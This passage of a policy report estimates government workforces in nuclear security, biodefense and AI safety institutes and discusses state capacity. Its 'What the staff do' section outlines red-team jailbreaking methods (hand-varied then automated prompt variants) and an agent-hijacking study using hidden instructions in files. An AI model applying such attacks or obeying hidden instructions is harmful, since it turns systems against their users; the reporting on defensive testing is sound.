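The defense side does more of its science in-house, and its staff figures are less reliable than ASPR's. The figures below are round numbers from different years, some include contractors, and each could be wrong by a hundred people or more.

The Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had between 800 and 900 military, civilian and contract staff in the late 2010s. The institute studies pathogens such as anthrax, plague and Ebola in high-containment laboratories, and tests vaccines and treatments for soldiers. It is the largest American institution whose work is almost entirely biological defense, so nearly all of its staff can be counted as biodefense workers.

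The Department of Homeland Security's laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, is also at Fort Detrick. It had about 180 staff in 2017, when the first Trump administration proposed closing it. Its staff assess how dangerous particular biological agents would be in an attack, and analyze evidence from suspected attacks for the FBI. A subsidiary of Battelle, a research contractor, runs the laboratory and employs the scientists, as contractors do at Los Alamos.

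The Army's Chemical Biological Center at Aberdeen, also in Maryland, had roughly 1,300 to 1,400 staff in the early 2020s. They develop detectors, protective masks and ways to decontaminate people and equipment. Their chemical and biological work is hard to separate because a good mask protects against both nerve gas and anthrax spores. Assigning half the staff to biology is a convention with no evidence behind it.

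The number of people working on biodefense at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency is even harder to estimate. The agency had about 2,200 staff in the early 2020s, roughly 1,400 of them civilians and the rest in uniform. Many work on nuclear weapons and arms control inspections. Its biological work includes a program that helps other countries secure their pathogen collections and detect outbreaks. The agency also manages much of the military's research on chemical and biological defense. If a fifth of its staff work on biodefense, that is 440 people, but the true share could be half or twice that.

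The Chemical and Biological Defense Program shouldn't be counted separately, because many of the people it supports are already included in the laboratories' staff. Congress created the program in the 1990s to bring the armed services' separate efforts under one budget, and it now spends well over $1 billion a year. Much of that money pays for work at Aberdeen, Fort Detrick, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and private firms. The program has a small office of its own and an acquisition organization that buys equipment, but other organizations employ most of the people it supports.

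Counting only staff at the two Fort Detrick laboratories gives a minimum of about 1,000 people for military and homeland biodefense. Adding everybody at Aberdeen and the threat reduction agency gives a maximum of about 4,600. Adding only half of Aberdeen's staff and a fifth of the agency's gives around 2,100. All three estimates exclude biological research at other Army and Navy medical laboratories, and troops who train to fight in contaminated areas.

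Calling all of these people risk-reduction staff is open to objection, because critics of biodefense research argue that every extra laboratory worker with access to the most dangerous pathogens adds some risk of an accident or a theft. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher at the Army institute. He died before any trial, and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from. In 2019 federal inspectors halted the institute's work on the most dangerous pathogens for several months because of problems decontaminating its wastewater.

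The institute's defenders can reply that nobody can test a vaccine against a pathogen without handling it. That is a reason to employ some people who handle pathogens, but it doesn't show how many are needed. The objection also applies to only a minority of the field, since most biodefense staff, such as BARDA's contract managers, don't handle pathogens.

### Porton Down

Britain's defense laboratory at Porton Down in Wiltshire began as a chemical warfare site in 1916. It is now the headquarters of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government agency that had nearly 5,000 staff in the mid-2020s, about 3,000 of them at Porton Down. Unlike BARDA, the agency employs its own scientists as public servants.

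Most of those 3,000 are not biodefense workers. The agency does research for the whole Ministry of Defence, including on explosives, sensors, cyber security and space. Its chemical and biological staff work closely together and are best known to the public for chemical work, identifying the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. If a tenth of the agency's people worked on biological defense, that would be about 500. That share is a guess, and we can safely say only that the number is in the hundreds.

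Military and public health work overlap at Porton. The UK Health Security Agency, which handles outbreaks, has laboratories next to the military ones, and its hundreds of staff there work on some of the same pathogens. Porton Biopharma, a government-owned company, makes Britain's anthrax vaccine nearby. Counting only the defense laboratory's staff excludes the employees of both organizations.

### Whether to count public health agencies

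The United States has the same boundary problem on a much larger scale. In December 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had 9,769 employees, the NIH 17,070 and the FDA 16,602, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Each had lost about a fifth of its staff or more since fiscal 2024. (Even these totals depend on the source. One of HHS's shutdown plans implies about 13,600 people at the CDC and a small sister agency, probably because it predates some of the cuts and includes uniformed officers.)

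The best argument for including them is that they do necessary parts of the same job. An attack with a pathogen may first appear as a few sick people in a hospital. In 2001 a Florida doctor recognized anthrax in a patient, and the state's public health laboratory and the CDC confirmed it, before anyone knew there had been an attack. CDC scientists also help test countermeasures against Ebola-like viruses and smallpox in their high-containment laboratories in Atlanta, and advise on who should get the drugs in the stockpile. NIH starts developing many of the products that BARDA finishes. According to ASPR's multiyear budget, NIH spent $2,852 million on civilian countermeasures in fiscal 2025, and BARDA spent $2,148 million.

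Organization charts also don't reliably show who does what. MichBio's *The Department of Health and Human Services to Make Significant Workforce Cuts* described the department's 2025 announcement that it would move ASPR into the CDC. Had that happened, a count that excluded the CDC would have left out all of BARDA, even though its staff were still doing the same work. But ASPR was still operating under its own name in October 2026, when its *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) invited applications for the National Biodefense Science Board.

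However, most people at these agencies work on something other than biodefense. The CDC has staff who study smoking and car crashes, and NIH has thousands who work on cancer and heart disease. If they count because a healthy, well-informed population copes better with an epidemic, then the nuclear total should include everyone who regulates civilian reactors and the AI total should include the government's whole cyber security staff, and the comparison would no longer be limited to specialists.

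The closest case is NIAID, the infectious disease institute of the NIH, which had roughly 2,000 staff before the cuts. About a third of its $6.6 billion budget goes to dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases, and radiation and chemical threats, according to Van Beusekom (2026), in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*. In early 2026 NIAID told its staff to delete "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has said that the institute is shifting from biodefense towards "conditions that people actually have", as quoted in R&D World's *HHS instability is testing America's hold on scientific leadership*.

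Deleting a word from the institute's website doesn't immediately change what its virologists work on. But if the institute also moves its money, a count based on its old mission will include more and more people who study allergies. This is a reason to count staff by current spending or current work rather than by the agency's name or reputation.

One way to count part of each agency's staff is to use the share of its budget that goes to countermeasures. That share was about 6 percent of NIH's budget of roughly $48 billion, about 5 percent of the CDC's and about 4 percent of the FDA's. Applying these shares to the December 2025 staff figures gives about 1,000 people at NIH, 500 at the CDC and 600 at the FDA, or 2,100 in total. This estimate has the same weakness as the budget-based estimate of NNSA's nonproliferation staff. NIH also sends most of its money to universities, so many of the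 scientists its countermeasure budget supports are grantees rather than NIH employees.

The table adds the groups together. It mixes FTEs with headcounts from different years, so only the rough sizes matter.

| Who is included | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| BARDA | 270 |
| BARDA and the stockpile | 450 |
| All of ASPR's budgeted posts | 950 |
| ASPR and the two Fort Detrick laboratories | 2,000 |
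| ASPR, both laboratories, Aberdeen and the whole threat reduction agency | 5,500 |
| The same, plus the countermeasure share of NIH, the CDC and the FDA | 7,600 |
| The same defense bodies and ASPR, plus all of the CDC and NIAID | 17,000 |
| The same defense bodies and ASPR, plus all of NIH, the CDC and the FDA | 49,000 |

A narrower sum gives a better count of specialists than any row of the table. BARDA and the stockpile have about 450 people, and the defense and homeland bodies have an estimated 2,100, for a total of roughly 2,600. Adding the 2,100 from the public health agencies brings the total to about 4,700. The larger total is closer to what the government devotes to biological threats, but the smaller one relies less on budget shares. Both include some chemical and radiological work and exclude the firms and universities where much of the research happens.

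## Staff of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023, and several other governments have since done the same. As in biodefense, nearly all of the institutes' staff work on reducing risk, although this is less true of the American institute than of the British one.

AI safety institutes employ the fewest people of the three fields, but their staff are hard to count. NNSA and ASPR report their own staff to Congress in budget tables, whereas the British institute is part of a science department and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. Staff totals for these parent bodies don't show how many people work in the institutes. Most quoted figures come from the institutes' own websites or from journalists, who don't always separate technical staff from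 other staff.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park in 2023. It started with some researchers from a taskforce that ministers had created earlier that year. By spring 2024 it had a little over 30 technical staff. In 2026 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, lists "100+" on its website, so its technical staff roughly tripled in two years.

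The institute's total headcount is less clear. The website lists policy, operations and strategy teams separately from the 100-plus technical staff, so the total must be larger. But The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put it at "roughly 100 employees" in May. Both figures could be exact only if the other teams had almost no staff, so the newspaper probably rounded down or mistook the technical figure for the total.

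If 100 technical staff make up between half and two-thirds of the institute, it employs 150 to 200 people in total. That share is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a research body that also briefs ministers, runs grant programs and handles secret material. The total could be somewhat higher, since "100+" is a minimum.

The institute's budget of £66 million a year is consistent with this estimate but doesn't prove it. If an average employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension and payroll taxes, 200 people would cost £30 million, a little under half of the budget. The entire budget would pay for 440 employees, but the institute also has to pay for grants, outside contractors and the use of AI models.

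The New York Times gives a much larger figure of £360 million in government backing. That is about five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year, so it is probably a multi-year total. Comparing it with an American annual budget would exaggerate the difference several times over. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of government computing facilities. It shares these with other researchers, and its annual funding doesn't include them.

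Pay limits how fast the institute can grow. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 a year, and some turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Some of them described the job to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty". People who see a job that way leave after a few years, so the institute must keep hiring to stay the same size. If the average stay were two years, a staff of 100 would lose about 50 people a year.

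The UK institute has had steady political support. In 2025 it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a more focused remit and a growing staff of researchers, engineers, policy specialists and operations people. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

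### The American center's three names

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute under an executive order from President Biden. On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department said CAISI would focus on American competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

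CAISI's name changed again in the autumn of 2026 because President Trump ordered federal agencies in late September to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already calls AI. The current name appears on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI and CAISSI are the same organization, so adding up figures for both would count its staff twice.

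The center's duties have changed more than one would guess from its staff titles. A NIST presentation (2026) lists five focus areas. Two are about security: helping people use American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The other three are helping the US economy adopt AI, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and tracking competition with China. The center also represents the United States abroad in opposing what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary foreign regulation.

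Under the definition used for the nuclear and biodefense workforces, risk-reduction staff include a researcher who tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not an official who argues against foreign AI rules. Some jobs, such as measuring how capable Chinese models are, could be counted either way. A strict count for the American center would therefore be lower than its total staff, as it is for NNSA, though the difference is much smaller.

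### How many people work at the American center

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams in Washington and San Francisco. They cover agent security, chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, assessment of the most advanced models, the use of AI in real workplaces, and partnerships. The page gives no headcount.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American center, which is the best clue to the center's size. It gave no source for the ratio and didn't specify whether it was comparing technical staff or totals. The American center would have fewer than 34 people if the British figure is 100, and fewer than 67 if it is 200.

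The center's budget implies a similar upper limit. Congress gives the center $10 million a year, which would pay for 45 people at ASPR's average cost of about $224,000 per employee if the center spent all of it on staff. Including the loan discussed below raises the limit to 67. The real number should be lower, because AI engineers probably cost more than ASPR's staff and the center must also pay for testing, unless NIST pays some of the staff from its other accounts. Both calculations are too rough to give a headcount, but they make it unlikely that the center has as many as 100 employees.

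Some people who work at CAISI may not be employees. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to join through federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements or nonprofit organizations. One of the six teams also takes part in a National Academies research fellowship program. A guest researcher paid by a university wouldn't appear in NIST's employment figures, and ten guests would noticeably change the headcount of an organization of a few dozen people.

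### Departures and the hiring drive

The institute's founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and news reports then said that NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 recently hired employees across the whole agency. Observers feared that the institute would lose most of its staff, since it was barely a year old and almost all of them were recent hires. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer than 500 people. Both numbers cover all of NIST, so neither shows how many people the institute lost.

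Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (November 2026) says only that the center "has experienced departures". Some of its best-known technical staff stayed after its name and the government changed. Transformer reported in July 2026 that Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was still the center's head of AI safety.

The center tried to hire more staff in the winter of 2025–26. The White House had given it seventeen tasks in the AI Action Plan. *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that the center wanted software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, computational biologists and measurement specialists. In a job notice for the team that assesses advanced models, NIST cited a "severe shortage of candidates" and used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency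 skip some of the usual federal hiring steps.

According to the careers page, none of the six teams was hiring by September 30, 2026. The center may have filled its jobs, run out of money or been waiting for new leadership. Without headcounts from before and after, the hiring drive shows only that the center wanted more people.

In April the center hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, as director, and the White House removed him four days into the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realizing where he had worked. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over later that month and resigned after about three months. Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports that the Commerce Department gave no public reason. The department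 made Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, acting head and said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the center still didn't have one in November.

The removal of Burns has a practical consequence for recruitment. Most people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. If a past job at one of those companies can cost someone a government post, the pool of candidates becomes much smaller. (The British institute's chief technology officer came from OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.)

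The center may also lose three senior officials to the White House. On October 12, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move them because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the three officials physically move, the center will employ three fewer people, but the government will employ the same number on AI safety. Three people would be a negligible share of NNSA's staff, but they could be 5 or 10 percent of the center's.

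### Money and the case for a larger center

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing agencies' technology. With half of the loan, it has about $15 million for the year.

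This explains two comparisons with Britain that appear to disagree. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer says that Britain has almost six times the funding. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million:

- $88 million ÷ $10 million = 8.8
- $88 million ÷ $15 million = 5.9

The first comparison leaves out the loan and the second includes it. Staff can spend the loan this year, but it won't continue, and an agency can't easily use it to fund permanent jobs. The ratio of about nine is therefore better for comparing lasting commitments.

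Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill that would give the center a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year. At a House hearing in July 2026, he said the center would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". That would be slightly more than the British institute's budget. Half of the $100 million would pay for about 220 people at ASPR's average cost per employee, or somewhat fewer at AI specialists' salaries.

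Obernolte had already proposed raising the bill's figure to $100 million and then withdrawn the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need. According to Transformer, House rules also prevented the increase, because members could not exceed a $20 million ceiling that the appropriations committee had set. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more money, partly because it has to recruit people who could earn far more in industry. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has also asked for it to get more funding.

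None of this has created any jobs yet. An authorization permits spending up to a set amount, but Congress must still provide the money in a separate law. Obernolte's $100 million is a sponsor's judgement about work the center hasn't yet been given, so it is more like NNSA's estimates of staffing need than a count of posts. Still, Obernolte follows the center closely and thinks its budget should be ten times its current size.

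### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force of people who already have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the government's personnel office, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). The vice president and the defense secretary are also members.

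Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that the force has 120 days to write a report for the president on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. Two people from outside the government, the former AI adviser David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, will take part. The published accounts don't mention the force having its own staff. If the members' agencies lend people to draft the report, those people are already in the agencies' headcounts. The force should therefore add nobody to a count of AI safety staff unless it becomes a permanent office with its own budget. Its charter allows the administration to extend its work or transfer it elsewhere.

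A count of the institutes' staff also misses some officials who are evidently working on AI risks elsewhere in government. The White House has created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which looks for cyber security weaknesses and manages access to certain advanced models. Morris noted that the center wasn't on the list of participating agencies. The British institute similarly works with the National Cyber Security Centre, whose staff aren't included in the institute's figures.

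### What the staff do

Much of the British institute's work is trying to make AI systems do things that their developers have tried to prevent. The staff who do this, called a red team, first ask a chatbot for dangerous help. If it refuses, they vary the request by hand and then use software to send thousands of altered versions until one works. They report the weakness to the company, which tries to fix it, and the red team can then attack the repaired system.

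The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts do this in May 2026, and they eventually got a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon. The red team had also recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained advice on hacking. By then the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested. These results show that a few people can find serious weaknesses quickly, but not how often a less skilled criminal would succeed without the company's cooperation.

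Its tests of hacking ability work differently, because they measure whether a model can do the job at all. One test requires a model to break into a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. A long sequence is a harder test than separate puzzles, because a model that fails at one step may not reach the next. But a test network usually lacks the security staff who watch a real one, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-defended company.

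The British institute can also work fast. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws across the internet. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited them widely. A government that had to hire specialists first could not have worked this quickly, which is a good reason to keep a permanent staff even when there is nothing urgent to test.

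By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In 2025 it also produced a study of political persuasion with over 76,000 participants, software that other researchers use for their own tests, and exercises that helped officials plan for an AI emergency. Some of the work depended on outsiders, including a project with Grey Swan, a security company, in which people attacked AI agents and found 62,000 vulnerabilities. The institute also distributes more than £15 million in grants to other researchers, so, like BARDA, it pays for work by people outside its headcount.

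The American center does similar testing on a smaller scale. In one set of experiments, its staff studied hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or file so that an AI agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. They built a copy of a common office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tried the attacks there. They also wrote a program that searches for better attacks by keeping the ones that work, altering them and trying again. They measured a model's security by how much searching the program needed to break it, and by this measure Chinese models were more vulnerable than American ones.

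The center gets help from a taskforce of experts at the energy, health, defense and homeland security agencies. It also has agreements with outside testing groups, and with AI companies that let its staff see some models before release. These arrangements let a small staff cover more subjects than it could alone, but the center still needs someone with time to manage each one.

The center's recent output is hard to judge. Transformer reported that the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why, though NIST's website still carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. Documents released with new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none. Britain's larger staff may explain the difference.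 But the American center shares its results with companies confidentially, and it may have found problems that neither it nor the companies have made public.

Neither body can compel a company to do anything. The British institute has no regulatory power and doesn't receive information about how the leading companies train their models. The American center's agreements are voluntary. Unlike the nuclear inspectors in Vienna, the staff of these bodies have no treaty-based right of access.

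### The European Union and other governments

Unlike most AI safety institutes, the European Union's AI Office enforces a law. It opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission and supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models. The Commission planned for about 140 staff, and the office had roughly 125 in 2025.

That number isn't comparable with the British one, because the office also promotes the European AI industry, funds research and coordinates national regulators. Its staff include many lawyers and policy officials, and only its AI safety unit, one of several units, does work that closely resembles the institutes'. Counting all 125 people as AI safety staff would overstate the total, just as counting everyone at ASPR would overstate the number of biodefense workers.

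Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government technology agency. It had about 30 people in late 2025. The government said then that it wanted to double that number quickly and eventually reach about 200, which it described as the British level. That description lends some support to the higher estimate of the British total.

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within a state electronics research institute and planned to have about 30 staff. Singapore made an existing research center at Nanyang Technological University its institute. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an institute that funds both government and outside researchers. India chose a network of universities and other partners around a small central body. The staff counts for Singapore, Canada and India depend heavily on whether they include university researchers.

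Australia, China and France have similar bodies. France's brings together existing public organizations, so most of its staff already worked for the government or a state laboratory. Creating an institute this way doesn't necessarily increase the number of people working on AI safety.

### Whether "one to two hundred" still holds

In the table, "not given" means the named source doesn't include the figure. "Unchecked" marks a round number that needs confirming against an official document, and "not checked" marks a missing figure that an official source may well have.

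| Body | Date | Technical staff | Total staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Spring 2024 | Over 30 (unchecked) | Not checked | Attributed to the institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | 100+ | Not given | AI Security Institute |
| UK AI Security Institute | May 2026 | Not given | Roughly 100 | The New York Times |
| US center (CAISSI) | November 2026 | Not given | Not given | NIST |
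| EU AI Office, all units | 2025 | Not checked | About 125 (unchecked) | Attributed to the European Commission |
| EU AI Office, safety unit only | – | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| Japan | Late 2025 | Not checked | About 30 (unchecked) | Attributed to the Japanese government |
| South Korea | 2024 | Not checked | About 30 planned (unchecked) | Attributed to the South Korean government |
| Singapore | – | Not checked | Not checked | – |
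| Canada | – | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| India | – | Not checked | Not checked | – |

"One to two hundred" is still a fair description of the British institute, whether it refers to technical staff or all staff. It is too high for the American center and probably for every other national institute in the table. The EU AI Office falls within the range only if the count includes people who do other work.

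The figure for all the bodies together is now too low if it means total staff, since the lowest British figure plus the whole EU office already comes to 225. Taking 175 for Britain, 50 for the United States, 125 for the EU and 30 each for Japan and South Korea gives 410, without counting anyone in Singapore, Canada, India, Australia, China or France. The true total could easily be a hundred higher or lower. If the count includes only technical staff, and only the safety unit in Brussels, the total could be around 200, and more than half of those people may work in London.

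## What the ratios show about state capacity

People usually cite these staff numbers to support a conclusion about governments. Written out, the argument is:

1. The number of people a government employs on a danger measures its capacity to deal with it. (State capacity means a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do.)
2. The nuclear, biodefense and AI counts measure the same kind of thing.
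3. The nuclear count is hundreds of times larger than the AI count.
4. Therefore the state has hundreds of times more capacity on nuclear risk than on AI risk.

Every premise of the argument has problems, though the conclusion could still be true. The arithmetic is the easiest to check.

### The ratios between and within countries

The familiar ratio of about 600 to 1 compares NNSA's 59,000 contractor employees and 1,846 federal posts with the 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. The 100 is a minimum, so the true ratio is somewhat lower. The ratio also counts all of NNSA's staff but only the institute's technical staff. NNSA's site totals don't separate technical staff from the rest, so the practical remedy is to count all of the institute's staff, perhaps 175 people.

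The table shows both versions, and a third that uses a rough figure of 50 people for the American center.

| Who is counted | People | Per 100 UK technical staff | Per 175 UK staff of all kinds | Per 50 staff at the US center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, contractors and federal staff | 60,800 | 600 to 1 | 350 to 1 | 1,200 to 1 |
| NNSA nonproliferation (estimate) | 6,000 | 60 to 1 | 34 to 1 | 120 to 1 |
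| US biodefense specialists (estimate) | 2,600 | 26 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 52 to 1 |
| NNSA federal staff only | 1,846 | 18 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 37 to 1 |
| ASPR posts | 950 | 9.5 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| BARDA posts | 268 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

Only the last column compares one American workforce with another, and it depends on the least reliable number in the table, the center's headcount. The top ratio is about 2,000 to 1 if the center has 30 people and about 900 to 1 if it has 67.

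Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment employs roughly 9,000 people, or about 50 for each person at the country's AI institute. If Porton Down has about 500 biological defense staff, they outnumber the institute's staff by about 3 to 1. There is no usable count of British nonproliferation staff.

The nuclear workforce is about 50 times the size of the AI workforce in Britain and about 1,200 times in the United States. The familiar ratio of 600 to 1 describes neither country, because it divides the American nuclear workforce by the staff of Britain's AI institute. It also obscures how the two countries differ. America's nuclear complex is almost seven times the size of Britain's, while its AI center is less than a third the size of Britain's institute.

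Counting only staff who work on reducing risk, the United States has about 6,000 people in nuclear nonproliferation and about 50 at the AI center, a ratio of 120 to 1. Both figures are uncertain, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 75 to more than 200. A strict count would also exclude the center's staff who promote American AI abroad, which would raise the ratio. It is therefore roughly right to say that the US government has a hundred times as many people preventing nuclear disasters as AI disasters. The available figures don't support the same claim about Britain.

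### Who owns the dangerous technology

Most of the gap comes from what each government has chosen to own. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The government still owns the warheads and the plants that make them, so a count of government workers includes the people who guard and maintain them.

In biodefense the government is mainly a customer, which is how BARDA can manage more than $2 billion a year with 268 people.

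Private firms fund and build AI systems, and the state mostly tests them, relying on the firms even for that. In October 2026 Britain announced a £100 million government laboratory, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will study dangers from AI and depend on AI companies' models as its main tool. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will support the work with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, though the credits probably cost the two companies much less than their face value.

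A change of ownership alone can greatly change the ratios. If the US government bought an AI company with 5,000 employees and changed nothing else about it, the government's AI workforce would grow about a hundredfold. The American ratio would fall from 1,200 to 1 to about 12 to 1, although no model would be any safer.

Governments do have less capacity in AI than in nuclear weapons, but their lack of control over AI developers is better evidence of this than their staff numbers. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the British institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that for each person working to prevent an AI catastrophe, many more are making the systems more capable. NNSA has a similar imbalance, with about nine people working on weapons for each one on nonproliferation. But NNSA's weapons workers are at government sites and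 follow government orders, so a president can have them stop making a part or move scientists from design to detection, whereas no government can reassign an AI company's engineers to safety work.

### Money per worker

Some comparisons use budgets instead of headcounts, to allow for differences in how the agencies work. The figures below exclude NNSA's Naval Reactors program because the count of 59,000 contractor employees doesn't include that program's laboratory. NNSA's budget figures come from the Congressional Research Service.

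- NNSA in fiscal 2026: ($25,404 million − $2,134 million) ÷ 60,846 people = about $380,000 per worker
- BARDA in fiscal 2026, counting development and BioShield: ($1,050 million + $850 million) ÷ 268 people = about $7.1 million per worker

The ratio overstates how much more BARDA does with each person. Its spending per person is almost 19 times NNSA's, but its headcount leaves out the scientists and factory workers who do most of the work it pays for, while NNSA's includes them. If BARDA's firms employ about 1,900 people on its development projects, as a rough calculation suggested earlier, counting them would lower its spending per person to about $900,000. Counting the workers who make the products BioShield buys would lower it further.

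When only federal staff are counted at both agencies, NNSA's officials oversee about $12.6 million each, well above the figure for BARDA.

The British institute spends about $500,000 a year per employee, if it has 175 employees. That is fairly close to NNSA's figure, but only by coincidence, since NNSA spends much of its money on buildings and materials, while the institute spends much of its budget on grants and the use of AI models. The American center's figure would be $200,000, but the estimate of 50 staff is already partly based on the budget, so we learn very little from dividing the budget by it.

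Productivity is output divided by input, but each of these ratios divides one input by another, so none of them measures productivity. If Congress granted NNSA's full request for fiscal 2027 and the contractors hired nobody, money per worker would rise by 30 percent, to about $500,000. Almost half of the requested increase is for rebuilding the capacity to make weapon parts. The same staff would have more buildings and machinery, but whether they produced more would depend on whether the new plants worked.

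### Inputs, autonomy and results

*What Is Governance?*, by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013), explains why it is hard to measure how well a government does its job. Fukuyama defines governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services. He considers four ways to judge it: procedures, such as whether officials get their jobs on merit; capacity, which he defines as both resources and the professional quality of the staff; output, meaning the results people get; and autonomy, meaning how much freedom officials have from detailed political instructions.

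A headcount measures only part of one of these, the resources. Fukuyama's main example of a resource is tax revenue, and he points out that it reflects what a government has decided to collect, which may be far less than it could. The United States raised much more in the two world wars than in peacetime. Likewise, the American center's staff of 50 reflects how many people the government has chosen to hire so far. A government that badly wanted 500 AI testers could probably hire many of them, though its pay scales would make that harder.

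Headcounts also don't measure how skilled employees are or how well an agency can use their skills. The British institute hires researchers who could work at the leading AI companies, but it has trouble using all of them fully. Wallich told GovInsider that lengthy security checks can keep experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. The headcount includes these experts even when they can't join those discussions. He also said that standardized interviews and name-blind recruitment can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. The institute has tried a faster hiring route, which he thinks helps.

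The American center looks weakest on autonomy. Fukuyama argues that the best amount of autonomy lies between two extremes. Officials can't use their judgment if they must follow a detailed rule for everything, and they start to set their own goals if they answer to nobody, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did. He adds that more skilled staff should get more autonomy, because their training makes them more trustworthy and outsiders find it hard to judge their work.

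By that standard, a small group of AI specialists should have a few broad instructions and considerable freedom in how to carry them out. The AI Action Plan instead gave the center seventeen tasks, or about one for every three people. According to NIST, this work includes checking whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions and helping to write security standards for data centers. Both may be worth doing, but they take time from a very small staff.

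The center also has several bosses. CNA relayed a report that in April 2026 the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, the science adviser and the national cyber director, to help manage it. The director of NIST has run it since July, and the director of national intelligence has coordinated federal AI policy since October. Fukuyama says agencies commonly fail this way, because different superiors give them conflicting instructions.

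Critics of the White House's growing role, quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), worry that officials could alter or play down the center's findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Fukuyama's argument doesn't require an agency to be independent of elected leaders, so who the center reports to matters less than whether anyone interferes with its test results. Outsiders would find it hard to detect interference because the center stopped publishing its model assessments in June.

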